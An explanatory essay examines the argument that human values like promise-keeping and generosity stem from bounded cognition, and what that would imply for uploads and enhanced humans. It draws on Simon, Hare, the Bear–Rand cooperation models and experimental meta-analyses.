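# Bounded cognition as a source of human values, and what follows for uploads and cognitively enhanced humans

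## The argument and the terms it uses

*Bounded cognition* means thinking under tight limits, as humans do. People have little time to learn, their brains compute slowly, their memories fade, they can attend to only one or two things at once, and they can share thoughts only through speech, writing or gesture. Several writers have argued that people care about honesty, friendship, fairness or forgiveness partly because of these limits. If they are right, someone who got rid of the limits, by altering their brain or moving to a computer that emulates it, might lose some of those values too.

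Promise-keeping shows how that could happen. A woman promises to help a friend move house on Saturday, and on Friday she gets a better invitation. She helps her friend anyway because she promised, without working out the consequences of each choice. Suppose she were then offered a mind that could work out every consequence of every act open to her, including how hurt the friend would be if she broke her promise, who would hear of it, and how it would affect her over the next thirty years. With such a mind she might still turn up nearly every Saturday, because being reliable usually has better consequences. But on some Saturday breaking the promise would have better consequences, and it is unclear what would then make her keep it.

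### The limits and what they force a mind to do

The study of limited minds owes most to Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist. The economic theory of the 1950s assumed a person who knows all the options, foresees the outcome of each and can work out which is best. Simon wanted a theory fitted to real organisms and called its subject bounded rationality. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon 2008) defines this as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts Simon's example of chess, in which a player using the textbook method would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed that people "satisfice" instead. They set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it, as a driver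 does when looking for a parking space. It can even be wiser not to calculate. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet money on some remote digit of π. Under classical theory, that person should compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

Simon left the idea loose on purpose, according to Tom Griffiths, in *Humans* (2019). Griffiths, who works on psychology and computer science at Princeton, prefers a tighter version: among the strategies a limited mind can actually carry out, the rational one is the best once the cost of thinking counts against it. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the formula. A classical agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, where *u(x)* stands for how good an outcome *x* is. A bounded agent also has to pick which computation *c* to run, and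 looks for the one that maximises

$$\max_a E_{p_c(x|a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here $p_c(x|a)$ is the computation's estimate of how likely each outcome *x* is if the agent does *a*. A *heuristic* is a simple rule that someone uses because working out the best action each time takes too much effort. In these terms, it is a computation *c* that needs little effort and does well enough.

Griffiths traces the character of human intelligence to three limits. The first is time. A life supplies well under a million hours of experience, and some things must be learned from far less. A person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to learn. With so little data, a mind has to draw conclusions that go beyond the evidence, so it needs built-in expectations about which conclusions are likely.

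A mind with limited computation has to break problems into pieces and reuse old solutions. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but listing the shortest solutions takes a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, and their methods fit into a short booklet and use subgoals, such as finishing one side. A mind with enough computation would not need subgoals, because it could plan straight through to the end.

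The third limit is communication. Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, so people teach, talk, write, divide up labour and build institutions that preserve what individuals learned after they die. The limits also compound, because a shortage of time makes slow computation worse and narrow communication makes it hard to use other people's computation. Griffiths does not list memory and attention separately, but they are scarce in much the same way, and the term "bounded cognition" covers them too.

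Griffiths applies this argument only to intelligence, but other writers extend it to values. The Rubik's cube example suggests why the extension is tempting. A solver aims to finish one side only because they can't plan the whole solution. If keeping promises is that sort of aim, a mind that could plan all the way to its final goals would not need it.

### Values, uploads and enhancement

In this report, a *value* is something a person cares about and treats as a reason for action, unlike a passing desire such as a wish for coffee. A value is *intrinsic* if the person cares about it for its own sake and *instrumental* if they care about it only for what it brings. Promise-keeping can be either. One person keeps promises to protect a reputation and another because breaking one wrongs the friend who relied on it, though the two may behave the same way.

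An *upload* is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Nobody has made one, and the technology is still almost entirely theoretical. A *faithful upload* would keep the original's cognitive limits. A *modified upload* would have altered speed, memory, connections or motives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* gives the standard bioethical meaning of *enhancement* as the use of biomedical interventions to improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Whether an intervention counts depends on its use, since the same ankle surgery can treat an injury or improve a cyclist's performance. It can also depend on the patient's healthy capacity. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* describes a woman whose healthy intelligence is far above average. Curing her of a disease is therapy even though it raises her further above the average, while a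 smaller gain for someone with low natural capacity would be enhancement. The boundary between therapy and enhancement matters little here, because the argument concerns *radical enhancement*, which raises a capacity far beyond what any human has had. Some writers class uploading itself as radical enhancement, but the argument depends on distinguishing the two, since moving a mind to a computer does not by itself make it quicker or better informed.

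### The five steps

With these terms in place the argument runs as follows.

1. Human values arose from cognitive limits, or presuppose them.
2. A value that depends on a limit lapses when the limit goes.
3. Uploading or enhancement would remove the limits.
4. So the resulting beings would lack human values.
5. That would be a loss, and a reason against making the change.

Beren Millidge states the first two steps of the argument in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). The talk is mainly about a future with many competing AI systems, but its account of human values is general. Millidge describes values as "some kind of distilled heuristic of the game theory underlying cooperation". People who steal and kill tend to provoke others into retaliating. Working out the exceptions takes more computation than anyone can spare, so societies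 teach flat prohibitions. An agent that could compute exactly when to cooperate and when to defect would not need the prohibitions, and at that point, Millidge says, "there's no real values anymore". Such an agent might well still cooperate every time, if the calculation always favoured it.

Millidge does not confidently endorse step 5. If minds could monitor one another so well that cheating became impossible, many human values would disappear, and Millidge remarks that this may be a good thing. A person can therefore accept the argument through step 4 without being troubled by the loss of those values. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher critical of radical enhancement, is troubled by it. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* treats Agar's case as an example of the worry that people will lose touch with the value of what they already have.

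Millidge's list of what cooperative values need is also a problem for step 1 as it stands. The list includes limited computation, but it also includes two capacities, memory for past dealings and decent communication bandwidth. On this account, a mind that better remembered who had helped it and who had cheated it would have a firmer basis for cooperative values, at least up to the point where nobody could hide anything. So "cognitive limits" is too coarse a category, and each limit needs its own test.

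### Three ways a value can depend on a limit

Step 2 speaks of a value that "depends on" a limit, and the phrase covers three different relations.

*Causal dependence* holds when the limit explains how the value arose. For example, Simon's *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) explains how natural selection could favour altruism in the biologist's sense, meaning behaviour that leaves the altruist with fewer offspring and others with more. Simon calls the disposition to learn from other people docility. Docile people pick up skills and manners that give them, on average, *d* more children than the rest. Since they cannot check everything society teaches them, they also absorb some lessons that benefit others at their own expense, which reduces their average number of children by *c*. Everyone benefits equally from these sacrifices, docile or not, so docile people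 have a net advantage of *d* − *c* children, and altruism spreads as long as *c* is less than *d*. The explanation depends on bounded rationality, because people who could tell perfectly which lessons were for their own good would be able to learn the skills without making the sacrifices.

*Content dependence* holds when the value makes sense only for beings with the limit. Trust may be an example, because trusting a friend's word means relying on it when one cannot check for oneself. Two minds that could read each other directly would have no occasion for trust, but this would not make them distrustful.

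*Authority dependence* holds when the value gives reasons only to beings with the limit, even though others can understand it. The woman with the Saturday promise may follow a rule of never reopening the question once she has given her word, and she has good grounds to, since any calculation she made on Friday night would be hurried and biased towards the party. The enhanced mind has no such grounds, though it can understand the rule, as an adult swimmer understands a notice telling children to stay in the shallow end. A broader version appears in *Technological Transcendence*: if what one should do is relative to human nature, a change in one's nature could require a change in one's ethics, and human virtues such as courage and loyalty might not be virtues in a cyborg.

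Causal dependence alone is not enough to justify step 2. A man who took up walking because he could not afford the bus may still love walking after he becomes rich. Simon's altruists are in a similar position. Simon notes that guilt and shame tend to enforce even the sacrifices that people recognise as sacrifices, so an altruist who suddenly saw how much she was sacrificing would not stop being kind for that reason. Simon's model does predict a slower change. The mechanism that spreads altruism would work less well in a population whose members could all tell which behaviours were sacrifices.

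Griffiths's formula illustrates the same point. If computation used no resources, the agent would run different computations and often choose different actions, but *u*, the measure of how good outcomes are, would stay the same. Griffiths draws a related distinction in noting that people's inability to discover a cure for cancer does not mean they have no interest in one. So if the promise-keeper's concern for her friend belongs to *u*, the new mind will make her better at acting on it, and she will count a broken promise as bad in itself. If she kept promises only because doing so was a computation, *c*, that used few resources, she will stop. Millidge in effect claims that human values are mostly of this second kind.

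That is the crux of step 2, and it is hard to settle by reflection because a rule that begins as a shortcut can become something people care about for its own sake. Millidge's account allows for this. Cultures teach the rules as matters of duty, honour and justice, so a child who learns them that way doesn't learn them as predictions about retaliation. As an adult, that person may still refuse to steal when shown proof that one particular theft would benefit them. The formula takes *u* as given, so it cannot show where *u* came from or whether surgery drastic enough to remove the cognitive limits would change it.

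Content and authority dependence support step 2 better, but they still leave a gap before step 4. They show that a being without the limit would have no use for a value, or no reason to honour it. Such a being might hold the value anyway, as people care about many things they have no reason to care about. To conclude that the new beings would lack the value, one must add either that they would notice its grounds had gone and give it up, or that something would weed out those who did not.

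### Sotala's essay and the role of competition

The writer Kaj Sotala described such a weeding-out in an early essay, *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). The essay takes as its model a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA on a dish with the raw materials for copying itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make protein coats or do anything else except replicate, so the strands that copied fastest came to dominate. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. Sotala argues that human traits could be lost in the same way. In his account, constraints in the environment, the body and the mind have kept people in a small region of the space of possible minds, where storytelling, friendship and separate selves were adaptive. As technology loosens those constraints, those who shed the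 traits that have become a burden will eventually outcompete those who keep them.

Sotala's list of constraints includes both cognitive limits in the sense used here, such as having a mind separate from other minds, and other kinds of constraint, such as the inability to copy the best workers. The list runs roughly from mild to severe. Its first item, ignorance of the best strategy for getting what one wants, is the closest to the promise-keeper's case, and Sotala claims not to be much concerned about it.

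This route to step 4 needs only causal dependence, which is its main advantage over the direct route. The promise-keeper can accept the new mind and keep her promises for the rest of her life, and the change shows up in who prospers after her. But this route also needs competition and a lot of time, which the five steps don't mention. Sotala grants that the constraints take time to act, just as fish in a dark cave lose their sight over many generations.

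The analogy with the dish is also weaker than it looks, because Spiegelman had removed every task except copying, whereas uploads or enhanced humans would still have to deal with one another. Millidge draws the opposite conclusion from biology. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has taken over, because when one becomes common, its rivals benefit from specialising against it. Millidge also thinks harsh competition produced human kindness, since groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Which view is right depends on whether cooperation would still be an advantage among the new minds, which Spiegelman's experiment did not test because its RNA had nothing to cooperate with.

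If Sotala is right, step 5 also loses much of its practical force. A reason against making the change is most useful to someone who could prevent it by refusing, and Sotala expects refusal to achieve little: "If you don't do it, then someone else will." The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a single decision-making body at the top of the world order, with the power to control evolution. Sotala considered this remedy but doubted that it would work.

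## Limited computation: moral habits as substitutes for calculation

Slow computation is the limit that matters most to Millidge's argument, in which moral rules save people the effort of working out when cooperation benefits them. Millidge gives the example of AI systems that would not need to save this effort because they can work through the game theory of every encounter. Millidge expects these systems to keep cooperating and to have much that humans would recognise as civilization, but to have an "endless calculation of when is the optimal time to defect" in place of values. Defecting means taking the benefits of cooperation without doing one's share.

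The same reasoning applies to friendship. A man who treats his friends purely as a source of advantage has to estimate what each one is worth to him, decide when to let one down, and keep his lies consistent. That takes effort, and sooner or later somebody notices a mistake. A man who simply likes his friends avoids both the effort and the risk, and may end up better off. If affection spread for that reason, people with far more brainpower might lie and scheme more than people do now. They would still use some shortcuts, because any mind, however large, meets problems too big for it to work through. But they could choose a new shortcut for each situation instead of keeping a standing commitment to a friend.

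### Hare's archangel

*Moral Thinking* (1981), by the British philosopher R. M. Hare, gives the idea its best-known philosophical form. It divides moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they grew up with, such as telling the truth. At the critical level, they work out what to do from the facts, giving everyone's preferences equal weight. Hare imagines an "archangel" with superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. The archangel can do all its moral thinking at the critical level, so it doesn't need simple principles. Humans need them because, as the London Review of Books' review of the book explains, they often have to act in a hurry and without knowing all the facts.

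Even humans have to think critically when their principles conflict. In a 1978 lecture printed in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Hare gives the example of a man who ought to take his children on a picnic and also ought to show a friend round the colleges, but can't do both. McDonough (1992) argues in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that such conflicts are much more common than Hare supposes, and that people often have no ready-made rule. If so, ordinary people already do a good deal of the archangel's kind of thinking, and it hasn't stopped them from caring about promises.

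Like Millidge's calculators, the archangel has no use for rules, but it counts the friend's interests as fully as its own. It would fail to turn up on Saturday only if staying away was better overall for everyone concerned, even counting the friend's disappointment. A calculator that considers only its own advantage would stay away whenever that benefited it. Which of these a faster thinker would become depends on what she cared about besides the rules themselves.

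Hare's archangel has three advantages over humans, and computation is only one of them. A faster brain would spare the promise-keeper from having to think in a hurry on Friday night. But if it didn't remove her bias towards the party, she would still be wise to stick to her rule, because she might otherwise just think of better excuses more quickly.

### The Bear–Rand model

Adam Bear and David Rand published a mathematical model in 2016 in which making thinking easier does reduce cooperation. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate, giving up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*, or defect by doing nothing. Each gains *b* − *c* if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. But a player who defects keeps *c*, whatever the other does.

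In the model described in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018), a share *p* of the games are repeated indefinitely with the same partner, and the rest are anonymous and happen once. In a repeated game, a cooperator plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Two such players earn *b* − *c* in every round. When a tit-for-tat player meets a constant defector, she loses *c* in the first round and then stops cooperating, so over an endless game both players average zero. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore earns more than defecting in a repeated game, while defecting always earns more in a one-shot game.

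The players cannot tell at first which game they are in. They can act on intuition, which gives the same response in both games and takes no points, or they can give up points to deliberate and find out. The number of points required varies at random from one decision to the next, just as stopping to think is more disruptive on a busy day. Each player inherits an intuitive response, a response to each type of game after deliberating, and a threshold *T*, the most points she will give up to deliberate. Players with higher scores pass on their strategies more often.

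Selection then favours one of two strategies. *Intuitive defectors* always defect and never deliberate. *Dual-process cooperators* cooperate by default but defect when they deliberate and find that the game is one-shot.

Cooperating by default is worthwhile if repeated games are common enough. A player who is surrounded by cooperators and has no time to deliberate gains *b* − *c* by cooperating in the share *p* of games that are repeated, and loses *c* in the share 1 − *p* that are one-shot. The gain exceeds the loss when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, for example, more than a quarter of the games must be repeated.

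The threshold comes from asking what she would gain by deliberating. If the game turns out to be repeated, she goes on cooperating and has gained nothing. If it turns out to be one-shot, she defects and saves *c*. The second case has probability 1 − *p*, so deliberating is worth, on average,

$$T = c(1-p)$$

and she deliberates whenever the price is no higher than that.

Suppose that *c* = 1, that 70% of games are repeated, and that deliberating reduces a player's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then *T* is 0.3, and dual-process cooperators deliberate 30% of the time. When they play each other, they cooperate in all the repeated games (70% of the total) and in the one-shot games where they don't deliberate (0.3 × 0.7, or 21%), for a total of 91%. If deliberating never reduces the payoff by more than 0.1, it is always worthwhile, so the players deliberate every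 time and cooperate only in the repeated games, which are 70% of the total.

| Highest price of deliberating | Share of decisions with deliberation | Cooperation in one-shot games | Cooperation in all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

So if people are dual-process cooperators, making thinking easier makes them less kind. They change at once, without waiting for selection, because they already stop to think whenever it is worth the effort. But once the most effort that thinking can require falls to 0.3, making it a thousand times easier has no further effect. People still cooperate with lasting partners however much effort thinking takes, so the woman in the example would still help her friend move. Strangers are the ones who lose out. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example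 of the tip that a traveller leaves in a restaurant abroad that she never plans to visit again. Writing for Evonomics, Bear and Rand describe such generosity as a default that "spills over" from settings where cooperation benefits the cooperator. They conclude that institutions that reward cooperation also create habits of virtue that people carry elsewhere.

### What changes when the assumptions change

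The result depends on the distribution of effort required to deliberate. Mosleh and Rand assume that every level of effort in the range is equally likely. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017) shows that other distributions allow the opposite kind of player to evolve. These *dual-process defectors* defect by default and use deliberation to switch to cooperation when the game will be repeated.

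A small example shows how this can happen. As before, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, but only 20% of games are repeated, and deliberating carries a penalty of 0.1 in four decisions out of five and 1 in the fifth. In a population of dual-process defectors, a partner in a repeated game cooperates 80% of the time. Finding out which game she is in is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48 to a player, so she deliberates when the penalty is 0.1 but not when it is 1. When she doesn't deliberate, she does better to defect, since cooperating would gain her 0.48 on average and lose her 0.8. These players cooperate in 16% of games. If the penalty were always 0.1, they would cooperate in all the repeated games, or 20% of the total. Smaller penalties for deliberating make these players more cooperative, so the direction of the effect depends on the players' default. Laboratory experiments have tried to find out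 which default people have.

Intuition may also be better at telling games apart than Bear and Rand first assumed, since people often have a sense of whether they will meet someone again. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) therefore lets intuition detect whether a game is repeated or one-shot, with 75% accuracy in one version. A third strategy can then succeed, in which players acting on intuition cooperate only if the game feels repeated. In that version, intuition alone leads them to cooperate in 75% of repeated games and 25% of one-shot games. When deliberating takes no time or effort, they cooperate in all repeated games and no one-shot games. If half the games are repeated, total cooperation is 50% in both cases, but deliberation directs all of it to people the player will meet again.

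When repeated games are common enough, selection favours players who ignore their intuitive cues about the game and cooperate in every game. These players could use the cues without penalty, but they do better by ignoring them. Bear and colleagues conclude that simple thinking can evolve because simplicity is itself an advantage, as well as because a mind can't manage anything more complicated. That weakens step 1 of the argument, since a simple moral habit need not mean that its owner lacked the computing power for something subtler.

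Deliberation can go wrong too. Suppose it identifies the game correctly with probability *y*. The player then saves *c* in only a fraction *y* of one-shot games, and she sometimes walks out on a partner she would have done well to keep. If *s* is the chance that the partner is cooperating in a repeated game, deliberating is worth

$$c(1-p)y - p(b-c)(1-y)s$$

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *p* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.9, the first term is 0.18. The second is 0.24 × *s*, which is at least 0.216 because *s* is at least 0.9 when everyone else is a dual-process cooperator. The value of deliberating is therefore negative, and the player should not act on her deliberations even if deliberating takes no effort. She should cooperate every time, even with strangers.

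An enhancement that only improved reasoning would reduce errors that come from muddled thinking, but not those that come from missing information, such as whether a stranger on a train will be a colleague next year. A mind that thought instantly but knew only what people know now could still have good reason to keep the habit of cooperation.

### Generosity under uncertainty

An earlier set of simulations separates the effects of uncertainty from those of slow thinking. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011), each simulated agent saw a cue about whether its game was one-shot or repeated and knew exactly how common each type was. It combined the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, so its beliefs were the best the evidence allowed. Agents in the first generation almost never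 cooperated in games they believed to be one-shot, as textbook theory recommends. The researchers then let the probability of cooperating under that belief evolve over 10,000 generations.

In one set of simulations, half the games were one-shot and the benefit of cooperating was three times the cost. An agent that believed its game was one-shot had a 16% chance of being wrong. Such agents evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96% of the time when those games averaged ten.

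This is because one mistake loses much more than the other. If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in a one-shot game loses 1. Defecting in a ten-round game earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while cooperating throughout would earn 20, so defecting loses 17. A 16% chance of losing 17 is worse than an 84% chance of losing 1. An agent that thinks the game is probably one-shot should therefore still cooperate, and a perfect calculator with the same evidence would do the same.

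In a second set of runs, Delton and colleagues replaced the ideal reasoning with a crude rule. Each agent compared the cue with a fixed cut-off, believed whatever the comparison indicated, and acted on that belief. This time the cut-off evolved over generations, until agents cooperated in about 60% of games that really were one-shot and defected in only 1% of repeated games. These agents were generous because they needed strong evidence before believing that they would never meet their partner again, whereas the agents in the first runs, which used no such shortcut, were generous even when they did believe it.

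In the first simulations by Delton and colleagues, generosity evolves among agents that already reason perfectly, which counts against the claim that moral habits are mainly substitutes for calculation. But generosity does fall when agents have better evidence about whether a game is one-shot or repeated. When the researchers made the two types easier to tell apart, so that agents who believed a game was one-shot were wrong only 7% of the time, cooperation among those agents fell from 96% to 47% in the ten-round case. If an enhanced person could nearly always tell that she would never see someone again, the chance of a later meeting would give her less reason to be generous. Delton and colleagues doubt that anyone could be entirely sure, because two people may meet again as long as both are alive.

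### Can the models accommodate altruism?

In all these models, cooperation survives only if it benefits the cooperator. In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant regard that as a serious defect in Bear and Rand's work. An altruist would want to cooperate even in games they knew were one-shot. In the model, anyone who defected in even a few of those games would score higher, so altruists would die out. Yet Myrseth and Wollbrant point to evidence that many people help others out of sympathy or because giving feels good, and that brain areas associated with reward are more active when people give to charity voluntarily. They conclude that a model of human cooperation should have at least one stable outcome in which altruism survives.

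The objection matters a great deal for enhanced minds. When a player in the Bear–Rand model deliberates, she considers only her own payoff. Someone who tips a waiter because she would feel bad about leaving him short still has that reason to tip when she is certain she will never return. The model therefore shows how enhancement would affect people who are generous only by default. Assuming that humans are like that comes close to assuming Millidge's conclusion.

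Selection does not always remove altruists. In the version of the model with social networks, Mosleh and Rand let players interact only with their neighbours and copy strategies from them. Clusters of similar players form, so a player who switches to defection soon ends up among defectors. When players have fewer neighbours than the ratio *b*/*c* (fewer than four if *b* = 4 and *c* = 1), selection favours cooperation in every game, including one-shot games. These players would gain nothing by deliberating, so making deliberation easier would make no difference.

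Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, review other explanations. Competition between groups may favour people who help members of their own group without any direct return, although they think the evidence for this is disputed. Helping a stranger can also reveal whether the stranger would make a good partner. Neither explanation depends on helpers being unable to calculate. Delton and colleagues add that even when generosity evolved because it benefited the giver, the resulting motive may operate without any prospect of gain. Evolved motives may also be harder to shed than habits learned in a lifetime, as a reply to Millidge's talk argues.

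### Refusing to calculate

People sometimes object to calculation even when it is easy. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is, though asking takes no effort. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a game in which thinking is effortless.

In each round, the first player receives an envelope containing the amount she could gain by betraying the second player. She chooses whether to open it, then whether to cooperate or defect. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If he continues, another round follows with probability *w*. Cooperating earns the first player *a* per round, so a lasting relationship is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) to her. The amount in the envelope is usually small (*L*, with probability *q*) and occasionally large (*H*).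 Betrayal hurts the second player so much that he would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the amount is small.

Suppose he leaves as soon as he sees her open an envelope. If she opens one, she has lost him anyway, so she may as well take whatever is inside. Leaving the envelopes sealed is her best policy as long as

$$\frac{a}{1-w} \ge qL + (1-q)H$$

If he objects only to actual betrayal, she can look freely, but she will then resist every temptation only if the relationship is worth at least *H*. With *a* = 1, *w* = 0.8, *L* = 2, *H* = 10 and *q* = 0.8, the relationship is worth 5 and the average temptation is 3.6, so a partner who never looks has no reason to betray him. A partner who looks will eventually find a temptation worth 10 and take it, so he can rely on her only if she doesn't look.

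In Hoffman and colleagues' model, not looking can also spread through a population by learning or evolution, so people need not choose it deliberately. It may simply feel wrong to look. The researchers use the model to explain why close friends don't keep track of favours, why voters prefer principled politicians to ones who consult their pollsters, and why someone in love ignores other possible partners. They also argue that not looking makes genuine altruism possible, because a person who thinks only about the good she does for others earns trust that a calculating helper would not. In one experiment they cite, people read about someone returning a lost wallet and judged that person more favourably for not hesitating.

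Refusing to calculate does not always benefit everyone. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that bans on taboo trade-offs can make society worse off, because people who campaign for the bans gain a reputation for being trustworthy while the harm falls on others. Their example is euthanasia. If enhanced people became willing to weigh such trade-offs, the change might be partly welcome.

If this account is right, abundant computation does not remove the reason for refusing to consider certain options. Friends would still want someone who did not check what could be gained by betraying them. But the account requires that other people can tell whether someone has checked. Humans give themselves away by reacting slowly, blushing, stammering or asking revealing questions. A mind that ran a thousand times faster could calculate the gains from betrayal within an ordinary pause, and its friends would see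 only an immediate yes. Refraining from the calculation would then earn it no extra trust, unless its friends had become correspondingly better at detecting such calculations.

A longer future together can also make looking harmless. If *w* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in the example, the relationship is worth 10, as much as the largest temptation. The first player can then open every envelope and still have no reason to betray her partner, so her partner no longer needs to mind her looking. If their friendship were that valuable, the friend who was moving could still count on the woman's help on Saturday, even if the woman worked out on Friday night exactly what the party was worth and told her friend she had.

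## Evidence on thinking capacity and cooperation

According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people cooperate by habit because working out their own advantage takes too much effort. If so, they should cooperate less when they have more time or ability to think, though Bear and Rand's model predicts this only where defection pays. Psychologists have tested the hypothesis on thousands of people, often by hurrying some of them and making others wait.

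### Ten seconds to decide

The usual test is a public goods game for four strangers. Each receives $4 and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 1 cent for every 2 cents she puts in. If all four give everything, each ends up with $8. If one keeps her $4 while the others give theirs, she leaves with $10 and they leave with $6 each. They play only once, so a player always earns more by keeping her money.

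In 2012 Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak added a time limit. Some students had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) reported in *Registered Replication Report* that, among students in that experiment who kept to the time rule, the hurried ones gave 15.3 percentage points more of their money.

Rand then pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016). Some used time limits, and others gave people a second task while deciding, tired them out beforehand, or asked them to trust their intuition. An Association for Psychological Science news article with the same title reports that 51 of the studies used games in which defection always paid and 16 used games in which cooperation could pay. As the hypothesis predicts, people pushed towards intuition cooperated 17.3% more where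 defection always paid, and there was no significant difference where cooperation could pay. The 17.3% is a relative increase, equal to about six percentage points of the money people had to give.

The replication by Bouwmeester and colleagues involved 21 laboratories in 12 countries and 3,596 participants. The laboratories registered their plans in advance, and Rand advised on the design. With everyone included, the hurried group gave slightly less than the group that waited, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.60 to 1.86 points. The result changed a great deal when the researchers left out people who had broken the time rule:

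| Participants included | Number | Extra giving under time pressure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 |
| Only people new to such games | 2,000 | −2.19 |
| Only people who understood the game | 2,304 | −0.64 |
| Only people who kept to the time rule | 2,276 | 10.37 |
| Only people who met all three conditions | 792 | 12.34 |

About 66% of the hurried participants missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early. Excluding everyone who broke the time rules therefore removes most of the first group and hardly any of the second, which can produce a difference in average giving even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose a third of people are naturally quick and give 70% of their money, while the rest are slow and give 55%. Both groups then average 60%. If the slow people are excluded from the hurried group only, its average rises to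 70%, ten points above the other group's.

Including everyone also has a drawback. If most people ignore the timing instructions, the effect on those who follow them will look smaller than it is. About 34% of the hurried group answered within ten seconds, against 7.5% of the other group, so the instructions got roughly 27% of people to answer within the limit who otherwise would not have. If the instructions influenced nobody else, the upper end of the confidence interval would allow for an effect of about seven points on those people. But they did influence others. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried participants took between 11 and 16 seconds on average and those told to wait took between 22 and 34, so the second group had roughly twice as long to think but gave about the same amount.

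Other research groups had also struggled to find the effect. *Is intuition really cooperative?* notes that 12 of the 27 time-limit studies in Rand's meta-analysis came from researchers unconnected with the 2012 team, and none of the 12 found more cooperation under time pressure. The paper's own experiment, designed to get more people to comply with the time limits, did find it.

A ten-second limit may not isolate intuition. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, points out that participants can think for as long as they like while reading the instructions, before the clock starts. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports an experiment that put a much tighter limit on the instruction page itself, and people then cooperated less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But, as Capraro also notes, people who have to hurry through the instructions may not understand the game.

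### How much of the effect is left

*A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022) describes a later meta-analysis that traced the overall effect to experiments that explicitly told people to rely on emotion. Across all 82 experiments, promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points. Without the six that used emotion instructions, the increase was 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Such instructions are risky because, as Capraro explains, participants may do what they think an intuitive person is supposed to do. For example, they can easily take an instruction to follow their heart as a request to be nice.

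Rand replied with a meta-analysis of 91 experiments, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*. With all participants included, intuition still increased cooperation in games where defecting earned more, and Costa and colleagues report that the effect remained significant without the explicit instructions. Neither side has conceded, but if the true effect is around one or two percentage points, it is only 4 to 8 cents out of $4. A theory that people are generous mainly because they haven't calculated the payoffs ought to predict a larger effect.

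Public goods games leave some room for strategy, since a player may give because she expects the others to. Dictator games remove this motive because one person divides money between herself and a recipient who has no say. In *Altruism, fast and slow?*, Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020) pooled 60 dictator game experiments, some involving donations to charity, with 12,574 participants in 12 countries. Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.070 to 0.041). The effect was significant in only 13 of the experiments, and in eight of those, intuition made people give less.

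An average effect near zero could result from opposite effects cancelling out, if some people are generous by instinct and others selfish. Fromell and colleagues looked for this by comparing men with women, large stakes with small ones, and students with other people, and found little sign of it. They also ran their own experiment to test whether choosing between one's own gain and someone else's uses up willpower. It should if intuition and deliberation favor different choices, whichever of them favors generosity. They found no evidence that it did.

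### People who thought about it and gave anyway

Participants in the replication who had to wait still gave a lot, and this result matters at least as much for enhanced minds. On average, they gave about half their money in the least generous laboratories and 80% in the most generous one. Some may not have understood that giving loses money, but among those who answered the comprehension questions correctly, the average contribution was still between 44% and 85% in every laboratory.

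Under Bear and Rand's model, these participants should have given nothing, because they had time to think, knew they would play only once and understood that giving would leave them poorer. Myrseth and Wollbrant pointed out that the model leaves out altruists. Altruists seem to be common in the laboratory, though people can also give because they like to think well of themselves or feel that the researchers expect it.

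The difference between a student who thinks for 25 seconds and a mind that thinks a thousand times faster matters little in this game, because there is hardly anything left to work out. The instructions include the sentence "Thus you personally lose money on contributing," so a faster mind would learn nothing more about what it stood to gain.

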